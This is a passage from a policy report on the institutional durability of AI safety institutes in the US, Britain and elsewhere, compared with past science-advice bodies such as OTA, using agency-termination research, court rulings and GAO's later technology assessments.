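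H.R. 9363 says the commerce secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or by making it a separate agency there. Transformer says the bill calls for this study, but the bill doesn't require it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security. But H.R. 9363 ties the center's publications to the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, and another department might put its own priorities ahead of that review.

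The draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would license independent auditors, and AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one. This would make the center more like a regulator and give large companies a stronger reason to care who ran it. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats disliked that provision, and by July the draft had little chance of passing in this Congress.

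H.R. 9363 avoids that fight, but Congress has little time left to pass it. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed the bill as in committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### Sidelined, or closer to power?

Transformer argued in July that the center was not in danger of closing but had lost its say in important decisions. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. The center's staff had apparently tested a model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's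 safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing.

A technical office can be useful without making the final decision. Like the center, PSAC never had that power, but presidents often followed its advice. The Mythos episode is more worrying because the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. The June order also suggests that the center is being sidelined, since it gave the new classified assessments to three other agencies. But Transformer reported that officials expected the center to play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for AI models, and Reuters says it has a role in the administration's plan for testing models before release.

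Some people quoted by the Associated Press think closer work with the White House could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Arthur Carty's experience in Canada gives this view some support, since his office became weaker after the government moved it out of the prime minister's department. A director who works with Kratsios every week would probably learn of an export-control decision before the press reported it.

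The center's funding has not increased so far. In November the Associated Press still put its allocation at $10 million a year. IFP says the administration prepared its request for 2027 before Anthropic released an early version of Mythos in the spring of 2026, so the proposed increase probably has little to do with Kratsios and Cairncross's role in managing the center. The executive branch can also help without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST can shift laboratory funds between projects and that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses.

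Critics worry that the White House might soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Keeping the center in the Commerce Department would not be enough to prevent this, because publication stopped while Fall was still in charge there. It would help more if the center published its findings and its director could refuse an order without losing the job. Neither is the case now, and the committee's bill would not guarantee either.

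The evidence through November suggests that the center has lost influence, although a few of its senior people may have gained some. If those people move to the White House, the next president could replace them on the first day in office, and the center would have lost its most experienced managers even though no one had decided to close it.

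## AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries

Britain's AI safety institute has no founding statute either, but its position has improved while the US center's has weakened. Since November 2023, UK AISI has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that housed it, and in October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million. Most other governments have also set up their institutes by executive decision. South Korea and the European Union have written theirs into law, but those laws leave ministers and commissioners considerable discretion.

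### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for some national-security dangers because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

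The institute was a directorate (a large internal unit) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no act to create it, so ministers could have closed it as easily as their predecessors closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2011.

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work more closely with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the changes "the logical next step" in the announcement, which the trade association ADS reproduced as *UK AI Security Institute established*. In a statement to MPs ten days later, which appears in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the government's plans for an AI-driven economy depended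 on reducing AI's risks. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that using advanced models in defense could itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit flaws in them.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the whole department in his first week. He divided its functions across government and moved UK AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet, but that it was unclear how much of AI policy he would oversee. One consultant who worked closely with the government told Ball that he had given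 up on getting anything done before September or October.

In October, the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department. A British reorganization of this kind normally moves civil servants along with their work, so it is more likely to disrupt their routines than to end their jobs. For the institute, the move was arguably a promotion. Arthur Carty's office in Canada had moved in the opposite direction, from the prime minister's department to the industry department, and lost influence.

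### Money and staff

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including some who held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer reported that its funding is almost six times the US center's roughly $15 million, which would put its budget at somewhat under $90 million a year, or about £65 million.

HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, a few days before the chancellor's Budget. The Treasury said the money was for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It did not say how many years the money would cover, although it gave an annual figure for another item in the package. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's budget by more than half. Even over four years, it would add about four times the US center's annual appropriation each year.

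The staff's daily work includes trying to make AI systems misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in an office on Parliament Square tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. A recent institute study found that the leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of the open models came from DeepSeek, whose models the US center used to evaluate in public.

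### Directors and the letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's leadership has also changed. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became interim director. A year later Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new prime-ministerial adviser "in due course". These changes were gentler than the White House's removal of Collin Burns after four days, but the institute lost a full-time leader who also advised the prime minister.

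By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023 and was now helping to run the institute under a Labour prime minister.

On November 29, the two directors warned in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed how uncertain they were. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

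The letter is good evidence that the institute has the prime minister's attention, but weaker evidence that it is independent. Burnham told the committee he had taken considerable advice before making his announcement, and the letter was probably arranged, since it arrived the day before he planned to speak. He also wanted the warning to be heard because he was about to propose international principles for AI. Nobody yet knows whether a prime minister would publish a letter from the institute that criticized government policy.

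### The law that has not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models. That November Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later neither had happened.

The government has seemed less sure of the idea since then. In October 2025, a minister was asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions and replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days afterward, Narayan promised in a speech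 to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026), which commits the government to very little.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models. The committee formally oversees the business department, but UK AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office, so the MPs pressing hardest for these powers do not oversee the department that would use them. Burnham's principles of November 30 included checks by independent experts, who might work inside the AI companies. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

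Giving UK AISI the power to demand models and protecting it by statute are separate reforms. Parliament could let the Cabinet Office demand access to models without requiring the government to keep the institute. It could also make the institute permanent but leave testing voluntary, as the American bill H.R. 9363 would do.

### Why ministers have kept paying for it

The most direct reason UK AISI still has money is that three prime ministers have backed it. Burnham's support is the most significant, because he was already breaking up the department and could have closed the institute with little extra effort. This does not explain why the prime ministers supported it.

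UK AISI's access to unreleased models probably explains much of why it has survived. When Caroline Spelman closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, she could argue that universities and learned societies now gave similar advice. A minister could not make that argument about UK AISI, because few outsiders can test a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models. A minister can point to these as results, which is harder to do with a report on policy options.

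The access is also a weakness. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) considers the institute highly effective but warns that its way of working is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute could lose much of its value without any minister deciding to close it. The US government could in principle have the same effect by restricting what foreign governments may test. In June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

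The institute's ties to the security services have probably also helped it survive. They gave a Labour government that talked mainly about economic growth a reason to keep paying for safety research, and ministers of any party are reluctant to cut something they have described as protecting the country. The ties cannot fully explain the institute's survival, since it had already survived the change of government seven months before it took its new name. They may also weaken its public support, because an institute that works closely with intelligence agencies will have more findings it cannot publish, and the public has less reason to defend work it never sees.

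UK AISI may also be too young to have faced a government that wanted to close it. From 1997 onward, about 4% of US advisory committees ended in an average year. At that rate, a body has an 88% chance of lasting three years, and even at the exceptional 15% rate of 2025 it has about a 61% chance. Surviving three years is therefore no sign of unusual strength, and OTA also looked safe at that age. Britain's governing party has changed only once since UK AISI was founded, and AI has become more prominent every year.

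### The other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, but they base that number on a 2024 agreement to form an international network, so it may include governments that signed before they had an institute. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* treats the institutes as a new model of governance and notes that some jurisdictions have moved from "safety" to "security", as Britain did.

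The funding and staff figures below date from each body's founding or soon after. A dash means there is no clear public figure. The last column runs only to the end of 2025.

| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Money | Staff | Change of leader it outlasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | – | Roughly 30 in 2025 | Prime ministers changed in 2024 and 2025 |
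| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024; later named in the AI Basic Act | A state-funded electronics research institute | – | 30 planned | President removed in 2025 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Ministerial announcement, November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | – | Prime minister changed in 2025 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Designation of an existing research center, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million, granted to the center in 2022 | – | None |
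| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, working through universities | About ₹20 crore ($2.4 million) for a wider safety program | – | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, January 2024; duties in the AI Act | The Commission's digital-policy department | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | None; the Commission's president was reappointed |

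None of the six was created by statute. Governments seem to have wanted an institute quickly, and an existing agency or university could supply offices, a payroll and legal standing at once. Singapore's institute was a research center before the government gave it the title, so it would keep some of its work if the government withdrew the title. Only the EU AI Office enforces rules as well as giving advice.

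Justin Trudeau's government launched Canada's institute in the industry department, where Carty's office had spent its last two years, but gave much of the research to CIFAR, a charity that funds scientists across Canada, along with C$27 million of the institute's C$50 million to pay for it. Research that CIFAR has already funded might survive the institute's closure, as the Council of Canadian Academies survived the end of Carty's office, although the charity's grant covers only a few years. A minister could close the part inside the industry department without going to Parliament. The institute outlasted Trudeau, who left office four months after its launch, but his successor, Mark Carney, belongs to the same party.

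### What the Korean and European laws require

South Korea's institute opened on November 27, 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on December 14 and passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on December 26. The act took effect in January 2026. Article 12 assigns the institute tasks that include analyzing the risks of AI, developing ways to test for them, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. The institute also helps companies meet the act's safety requirements for the largest AI systems, so some companies have a practical reason to want it to continue.

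As passed, however, Article 12 provides only that the science minister "may" operate the institute and that the government "may" pay its costs, within the limits of the budget. A minister who closed it would apparently not break the law. The American bill H.R. 9363 would be stricter, since it uses the words "shall establish". The Korean act's permission does not expire when the government changes. If one minister closed the institute, the next could reopen it without a new act, much as Congress could revive the Administrative Conference of the United States by funding it.

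The EU's AI Act protects the supervision of general-purpose AI models more firmly than it protects the AI Office, which carries it out. The act makes the European Commission responsible for supervision, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, which UK AISI can only request. The act requires the Commission to entrust these tasks to the AI Office, but it also preserves the Commission's right to organize its own departments and defines references to the office as references to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore probably merge or rename the office and reassign its managers, but it would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to change the law to end its duty to supervise the models.

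## What predicted survival: law, money, supporters and timing

Political scientists have traced more than a thousand American and British government bodies over several decades. They find that American bodies with a founding statute face roughly half the yearly risk of closure of those without one. A change of party raises the risk in the United States but apparently not in Britain. The best-known closures of science-advice bodies fit some of these findings, though there are only about ten of them. Pairs of examples are weaker evidence, because they can support almost any theory of why public bodies survive. For example, OTA closed despite having a statute, while UK AISI has lasted three years without one.

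### Why two studies of US agencies disagreed

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman checked which of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27 of them, about 15%, had disappeared, or roughly one in 300 each year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to list 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The paper gives this share as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

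The two studies' results differ mainly because they cover different agencies. Every agency on Kaufman's 1923 list had already survived for a time, and many performed basic functions that no government was likely to drop. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not appear in his data. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed agencies from the day they opened, so his data include those that closed young. Boin and colleagues found a similar pattern among 63 federal organizations founded in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Almost half closed within ten years, and only 16 were still operating in 2007.

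Lewis also defined an ending more broadly than most people would. An agency that changed its name, location and functions counted as ended, even if its staff carried on. Some endings therefore made an agency's work more powerful. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives the example of four narcotics agencies, counted as four endings, that the government replaced with a single, stronger one. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole into a larger one, counted as surviving, so the US center would count as having survived both of its renamings.

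### How researchers estimate the risk

The termination hazard is the probability that a body existing at the start of a year will end during that year. To estimate it, researchers count each body once for every year it existed. OTA, for example, counts as 23 agency-years, with a closure only in the last. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, an average hazard of 3.8%. At a constant hazard of 3.8%, about 68 of every 100 new agencies would still exist after ten years.

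Counting this way also lets researchers include agencies that still existed in 1997, whose full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make agencies look more fragile than they are, so researchers count the years each had survived by then without guessing how much longer it would last.

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to find out what raises or lowers the risk. The model lets the risk vary freely with age and estimates a multiplier for each characteristic, such as having a statute. A multiplier of 0.5 means half the risk at every age. If the risk is normally 5% a year, halving it raises the chance of lasting 20 years from 36% to 60%.

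### Law and elections in the United States

Lewis estimates that agencies founded by statute had about half the hazard of termination of agencies created by the executive. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, since an agency's defenders were then less likely to control either branch.

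In 2025 the US center had no statute, and the other party held both the presidency and Congress. Multiplying Lewis's two political effects suggests its risk that year was about three times that of a similar body under a friendly president and divided government. Three times a typical 4% is still only 12%, so the center was more likely than not to survive the year. The estimate is rough because Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the directory.

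The party that created an agency may also close it. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of the New Deal organizations that did not last. Many of those organizations were Depression emergency measures, and Democrats were still in power when the emergency passed.

In the 2004 article, Lewis tested several ways Congress can shield an agency from the president. It can create the agency by statute, keep its budget out of White House review, give its leaders fixed terms, or require members from both parties. Each was associated with longer survival, although the evidence for fixed terms was weak. Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to last 50 years. Agencies run by a commission were less durable than those with a single head, unless they also had fixed terms and members from both parties.

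Lewis argues that Congress's preferences change more slowly than control of the White House. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it. The theory is less useful for a body whose opponents are in Congress. Lewis classed OTA as shielded because its budget bypassed the White House, but the threat to OTA came from Congress.

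Some of the apparent benefit of a statute may come from the people who pushed for it. Congress tends to pass founding laws for bodies its members already care about, and those members may defend them later. Lewis adjusted for an agency's function and the politics at its founding, but had no direct measure of its supporters' strength. A law for a body with few supporters might therefore help it less than one would expect from the averages.

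### Age and deficits

According to an older theory, a new agency is in most danger at birth and becomes safer as it gathers allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected the danger to rise at first, because politicians need time to learn whether an agency performs badly and hesitate to close it when closure is expensive and hard to undo. Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones.

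The hazard started low, rose and then declined, but the peak is hard to place. The paper's summary puts it at five years and its conclusion at 12, and in one of its models the hazard in the second year is indistinguishable from that in the fifth. The evidence that the first year is safer than the fifth is fairly weak. The oldest AI safety institutes turned three in November 2026, so they are probably in or near their riskiest years.

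Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies created by a department were about 68% as likely to be terminated in a given year as agencies created by a president's executive order. Agencies created by statute were about 35% as likely. A department created the US center, so if these averages applied to it, a founding statute would cut its yearly risk by about half.

Fewer agencies closed when federal deficits were large, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. This link weakened when the researchers controlled for how many new agencies the government was creating, so it is not strong evidence that a small office is safe when deficits are large.

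### The British evidence

In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008. Advisory bodies made up nearly half of their observations, so this study is the closest match to science-advice bodies. They treated a body as ended when it was missing from the official yearbooks for two years in a row, then checked parliamentary records and news reports. They also counted mergers and replacements as endings.

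They recorded 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, a hazard of about 7.4% a year, nearly twice Lewis's figure. The broad definition and the many small advisory committees probably explain much of the difference. Substantial bodies with their own staff and budget had 54% of the hazard of advisory ones. Regulators had half the hazard of bodies that existed to represent interest groups. Bodies whose purpose was expertise had a hazard about 24% lower than the representative bodies, but that difference could be due to chance.

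Greasley and Hanretty expected changes of government to be especially dangerous for public bodies in Britain, where a majority in Parliament can abolish almost anything. They measured how far each government's policies were from those of the government that had founded the body, and found no effect on the body's survival. Right-wing governments ended more bodies, but they did not single out those their opponents had created. One possible reason is that each party fears retaliation when it next loses power. Another is that public bodies adapt enough to new ministers to protect themselves.

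The governing party changed only once during those years, in 1997, so the study is a limited test of how a change of government affects a body's survival. After the next change, in 2010, the new government closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution within about a year. The study's data would not have included UK AISI, because it is part of a government department.

### What the courts have left of a statute's protection

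OTA's closure showed that a legislature can stop funding a body established by statute. Such bodies are also vulnerable to the president, and recent American court cases concern how much damage a president can do to them without abolishing them.

In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals from the Federal Trade Commission to cover other commissions that can sue, issue binding rules or decide cases. A purely advisory body has none of these powers, so it may fall outside the ruling. But NPR reports that when Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, he named only the courts and the Federal Reserve. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court protected a member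 of the Federal Reserve's board from dismissal in a separate case.

Bodies that work for Congress seem safer. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". A revived OTA would probably qualify, but the US center would not, because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

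The administration has also claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, lets it fire career employees without following civil-service law. The courts have not settled this. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) reported in June that all the judges of the appeals court that handles most civil-service disputes would consider the claim. In October, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected it, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December, another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit to go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

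In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies keep planning mass layoffs, and let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 people, while lawsuits continued. Employees have since won some narrower cases. In September 2026 unions reached a settlement over the layoff notices that thousands of employees received during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025 (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*). The next month a judge stopped the Agriculture Department from moving about 2,600 employees or closing their offices while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*). The judge said the plan probably flouted Congress's authority (Raw Story, 2026, *Judge slams brakes on Trump's 'unlawful' plan*).

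Withheld money may be the biggest danger to a small body. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had appropriated. The Court also indicated that private groups probably cannot sue to enforce the main law against withholding funds. If that view prevails, a lawsuit like the one that kept the Office of Economic Opportunity open in 1973 would be harder to win. A statutory body would then depend on Congress or the congressional auditor to get its money released, and its staff might leave before either succeeded.

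### Ten closures and two survivors

The table compares ten closures with two bodies that lasted. "New party" means a different party had taken control of the government or legislature within about two years before the decision. The 2025 committee closures count as one case. A dash means there is no clear evidence.

| Body and year it ended | Founding instrument | Who ended it | New party? | Support when threatened | Unwelcome findings? | Claimed duplication? | Revival |
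|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House science committee and office, 1973 | President's decision; reorganization plan | President | No | Scientists, few in Congress | Yes | Partly | Office by statute in 1976; council by order in 1990 |
| President's Committee on Science and Technology, 1978 | Statute | President, by reorganization plan | Yes | – | None known | – | Council by order in 1990 |
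| Science Council of Canada, 1992 | Statute | Government, then Parliament | No | – | Disagreement over policy | Partly | None |
| OTA, 1995 | Statute | Congress, by defunding | Yes | House majority, but few new members | Disputed | Yes | None |
| Administrative Conference, 1995 | Statute | Congress, by defunding | Yes | Lawyers and judges | Minor | – | Under the same law, 2010 |
| Canada's National Science Advisor, 2008 | Prime minister's decision | Prime minister's government | Yes | Opposition parties | None known | Yes | New post, 2017 |
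| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, 2011 | Royal warrant | Minister | Yes | Weak | Years earlier | Yes | None |
| Danish Board of Technology, 2011 | Statute | Government and parliament | Yes | Weak in parliament | None known | Partly | Private foundation, 2012 |
| Canada's National Round Table, 2013 | Statute | Government, then Parliament | No | – | Yes | – | None |
| US advisory committees, 2025 | Mostly agency decisions | President and agencies | Yes | Varied | Rarely identified | Sometimes | Some merged or replaced |
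| Congressional Budget Office | Statute, 1974 | Still operating | Survived many changes | Both parties | Often | Overlaps with the White House budget office | – |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Parliament's decision, 1989 | Still operating | Survived three changes | Members of both houses | Rarely | – | – |

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost. Congress created it two years after OTA, and its findings are often unwelcome. In 2017 it estimated that Republican health bills would increase the number of uninsured people by more than 20 million, and some House Republicans then tried to abolish the office's budget-analysis division. The House rejected the proposal by more than two to one.

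The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is hard to close because Congress's own procedures call for it to estimate the cost of almost every bill that a committee approves. Without CBO, the president's budget office would be the main official source of figures, which neither party wants when the other holds the White House. The procedures required no such work from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so a committee could approve a bill without waiting for an OTA report.

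Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has lasted without a statute. It began in 1989 with outside money, Parliament took over its funding a few years later, and both houses made it permanent in 2001. It mostly writes four-page briefings that any member can use, so a newly elected MP has a reason to value it. It is also cheap, partly because other organizations pay for many of the doctoral students who write for it. It belongs to Parliament, so Caroline Spelman could not have closed it in 2010 as she closed the royal commission.

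### Which predictors hold up

A change of party is the best-supported predictor of closure, and came shortly before seven of the ten closures. Since 1969 a new party has been in its first two years in the White House about a third of the time, so chance might produce three or four cases in ten. The higher count fits Lewis's results, but the same election led to the closure of both OTA and the Administrative Conference, so they are not really separate evidence. They also closed under divided government, when Lewis would have expected fewer closures. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share of closures that follow a change of party could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

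Six of the ten bodies in the table had a statute, but the table cannot show whether statutes help bodies survive, because it leaves out the statutory bodies that did. Lewis's larger sample is a better guide to that question. The table does show that statutes change who makes the decision. In five of the six cases, the legislature had to act, by cutting off the money or repealing the law. The exception was the committee that President Carter abolished in 1978, using a reorganization power that presidents no longer have. Moving the decision to the legislature helps least where the government controls the legislature, as in Canada in 1992 and 2012. In 1995, having the decision in the legislature gave OTA several chances of rescue and a tied vote, but OTA did not survive.

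Money predicts survival less well than politicians' speeches suggest. Every known saving was tiny compared with the government's budget, and Lewis found no reliable survival benefit for bodies large enough to have their own budget line. Budget pressure may still give a government an excuse. In the British study, high public debt raised the risk for bodies in their third to seventh years but lowered it for younger and older ones.

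Claims of duplication are poor predictors of closure because politicians also make them about bodies that survive. OTA faced the charge for at least 16 years before it closed. Unwelcome findings clearly mattered in two of the ten cases, the White House science committee and Canada's Round Table, and may have mattered in others. But the Congressional Budget Office has survived for 50 years while offending both parties. Such findings seem most dangerous to a body that few people in power would miss.

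The clearest difference between the two survivors and the closed bodies is that many legislators regularly use the survivors. This plausibly explains their survival, but such a feature is easy to find after the fact in two survivors picked for comparison. UK AISI's access to unreleased models may make it similarly hard to replace. Being useful can also invite a takeover, as happened to the US vaccine committee in 2025.

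The bodies in the table also closed unusually late. The nine individual cases had a median age of about 23 years at closure, while the median lifespan in Lewis's data was ten. Bodies that close young leave few records and few former staff to write about them, so the famous cases provide little evidence about the risks in a body's first five years, the stage the AI safety institutes are in now.

Supporters may matter more than any other factor in the table, but their effect is the hardest to test. Historians usually judge a body's support after they know whether it survived, which makes a closed body's support look weak. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to measure interest-group support over time but left it for later research because it would have taken some 6,500 yearly observations.

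## Whether the work outlasted the bodies

An advisory body's work can survive after a government closes it. Its documents can stay in libraries, other organizations can copy its methods, and another office can take over the job it did for its clients. Occasionally its people keep working as a team. OTA's team broke up in 1995, but its reports are easy to find, parliaments abroad had already adapted its methods, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), now does a version of its job.

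### 755 reports

OTA's closing staff put all 755 of its reports on CD-ROMs, and the Government Printing Office distributed them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's final annual report, four academic libraries received complete paper or disc sets, and 11 other institutions received the reports from 1991 to 1995. The Government Printing Office, the National Academy of Sciences and Princeton University each hosted recent reports online, and Princeton later added the rest. More than ten years after the closure, the Federation of American Scientists opened another online archive, which also included interviews and memos that OTA had never released. OTA's managers wrote that the original effort to preserve the reports would not have been possible without the closing budget.

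Evidence that people used the reports after OTA closed is thinner and scattered. While OTA was still open, it reissued its 1975 study of oil-tanker safety after the Exxon Valdez spill, and commercial publishers reprinted at least 65 reports. Later, the National Academies cited OTA's 1983 polygraph study in their own review 20 years after it appeared. At a December 2019 hearing on science advice, Bill Posey, a Republican congressman, cited the 1984 missile-defense paper as a reason not to revive OTA. No one seems to have published a count of how often courts or researchers have cited the reports since 1995, so the archive's survival is weak evidence of how much people rely on it.

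### Methods that had already left the country

OTA reported that visitors from about a third of the world's countries came to learn how it worked. It said Austria, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had copied or adapted its style. But OTA was about to close and had reason to overstate its influence, and some of these countries might have set up similar offices anyway.

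The Europeans also changed the model a good deal. In the French parliament's office, created in 1983, members of parliament lead the studies with help from outside scientists. The German parliament has contracted the work since 1990 to a research institute, whose long studies are closer to OTA's. The Danish board added panels of citizens, and Britain's parliamentary office mostly writes short briefings. By 1995 each of these offices had its own budget and served its own parliament, so Congress could close OTA without affecting them.

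### An auditor takes over the job

Congress had no technology assessment program for six years after OTA closed. It then gave GAO $500,000 for a trial in fiscal 2002 (Graves and Schuman 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). GAO's first study examined using biometrics, such as fingerprints, for border security. Outside evaluators thought GAO "did a very good job" but warned that technology assessment needs a very different culture from that of an audit organization. Auditors mostly check what a program has already done rather than what a new technology might do.

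Congress made the program permanent in fiscal 2008, but it stayed small. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In January 2019, at the direction of Senate appropriators, GAO created a separate science and technology team with 49 people. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that the team would have 175 people that year and reported that it had published 32 assessments since 2019, on subjects such as fusion energy and generative AI. Critics had complained that OTA was too slow, but the GAO team sometimes answers technical questions from members of Congress within a day. It also writes two-page explainers.

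The team is larger than OTA's permanent staff of 143, but it also audits federal science programs and develops data tools. Graves and Schuman estimated in 2020 that a little less than half of the team's resources went to technology assessments. In 2025, 42 team members, about a quarter, had doctorates, compared with more than half of OTA's professional staff.

At the 2019 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), former OTA assistant director Peter Blair said that GAO involved fewer outside experts in its assessments than OTA had and still relied mainly on internal review. Most of GAO's assessments had also not begun with a formal request from a committee, and none had begun with a bipartisan request from committees in both chambers. GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, testified that the National Academies helped the team find experts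 and that outsiders reviewed its work. GAO had also just started including policy options in its assessments, as OTA used to.

Blair's point about requests still applied in 2025, when GAO said it often started assessments on its own initiative to anticipate several committees' needs. This lets the team start early on a new technology. But a committee chair who has asked for a study is more likely to read it, and to defend the people who wrote it when their budget is threatened.

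Another witness, Michael McCord, worried that agency officials would speak less freely to an organization that might later audit them. Blair thought combining audits with technical expertise could also help, because GAO might then judge the management of a federal program better than an OTA study alone could have.

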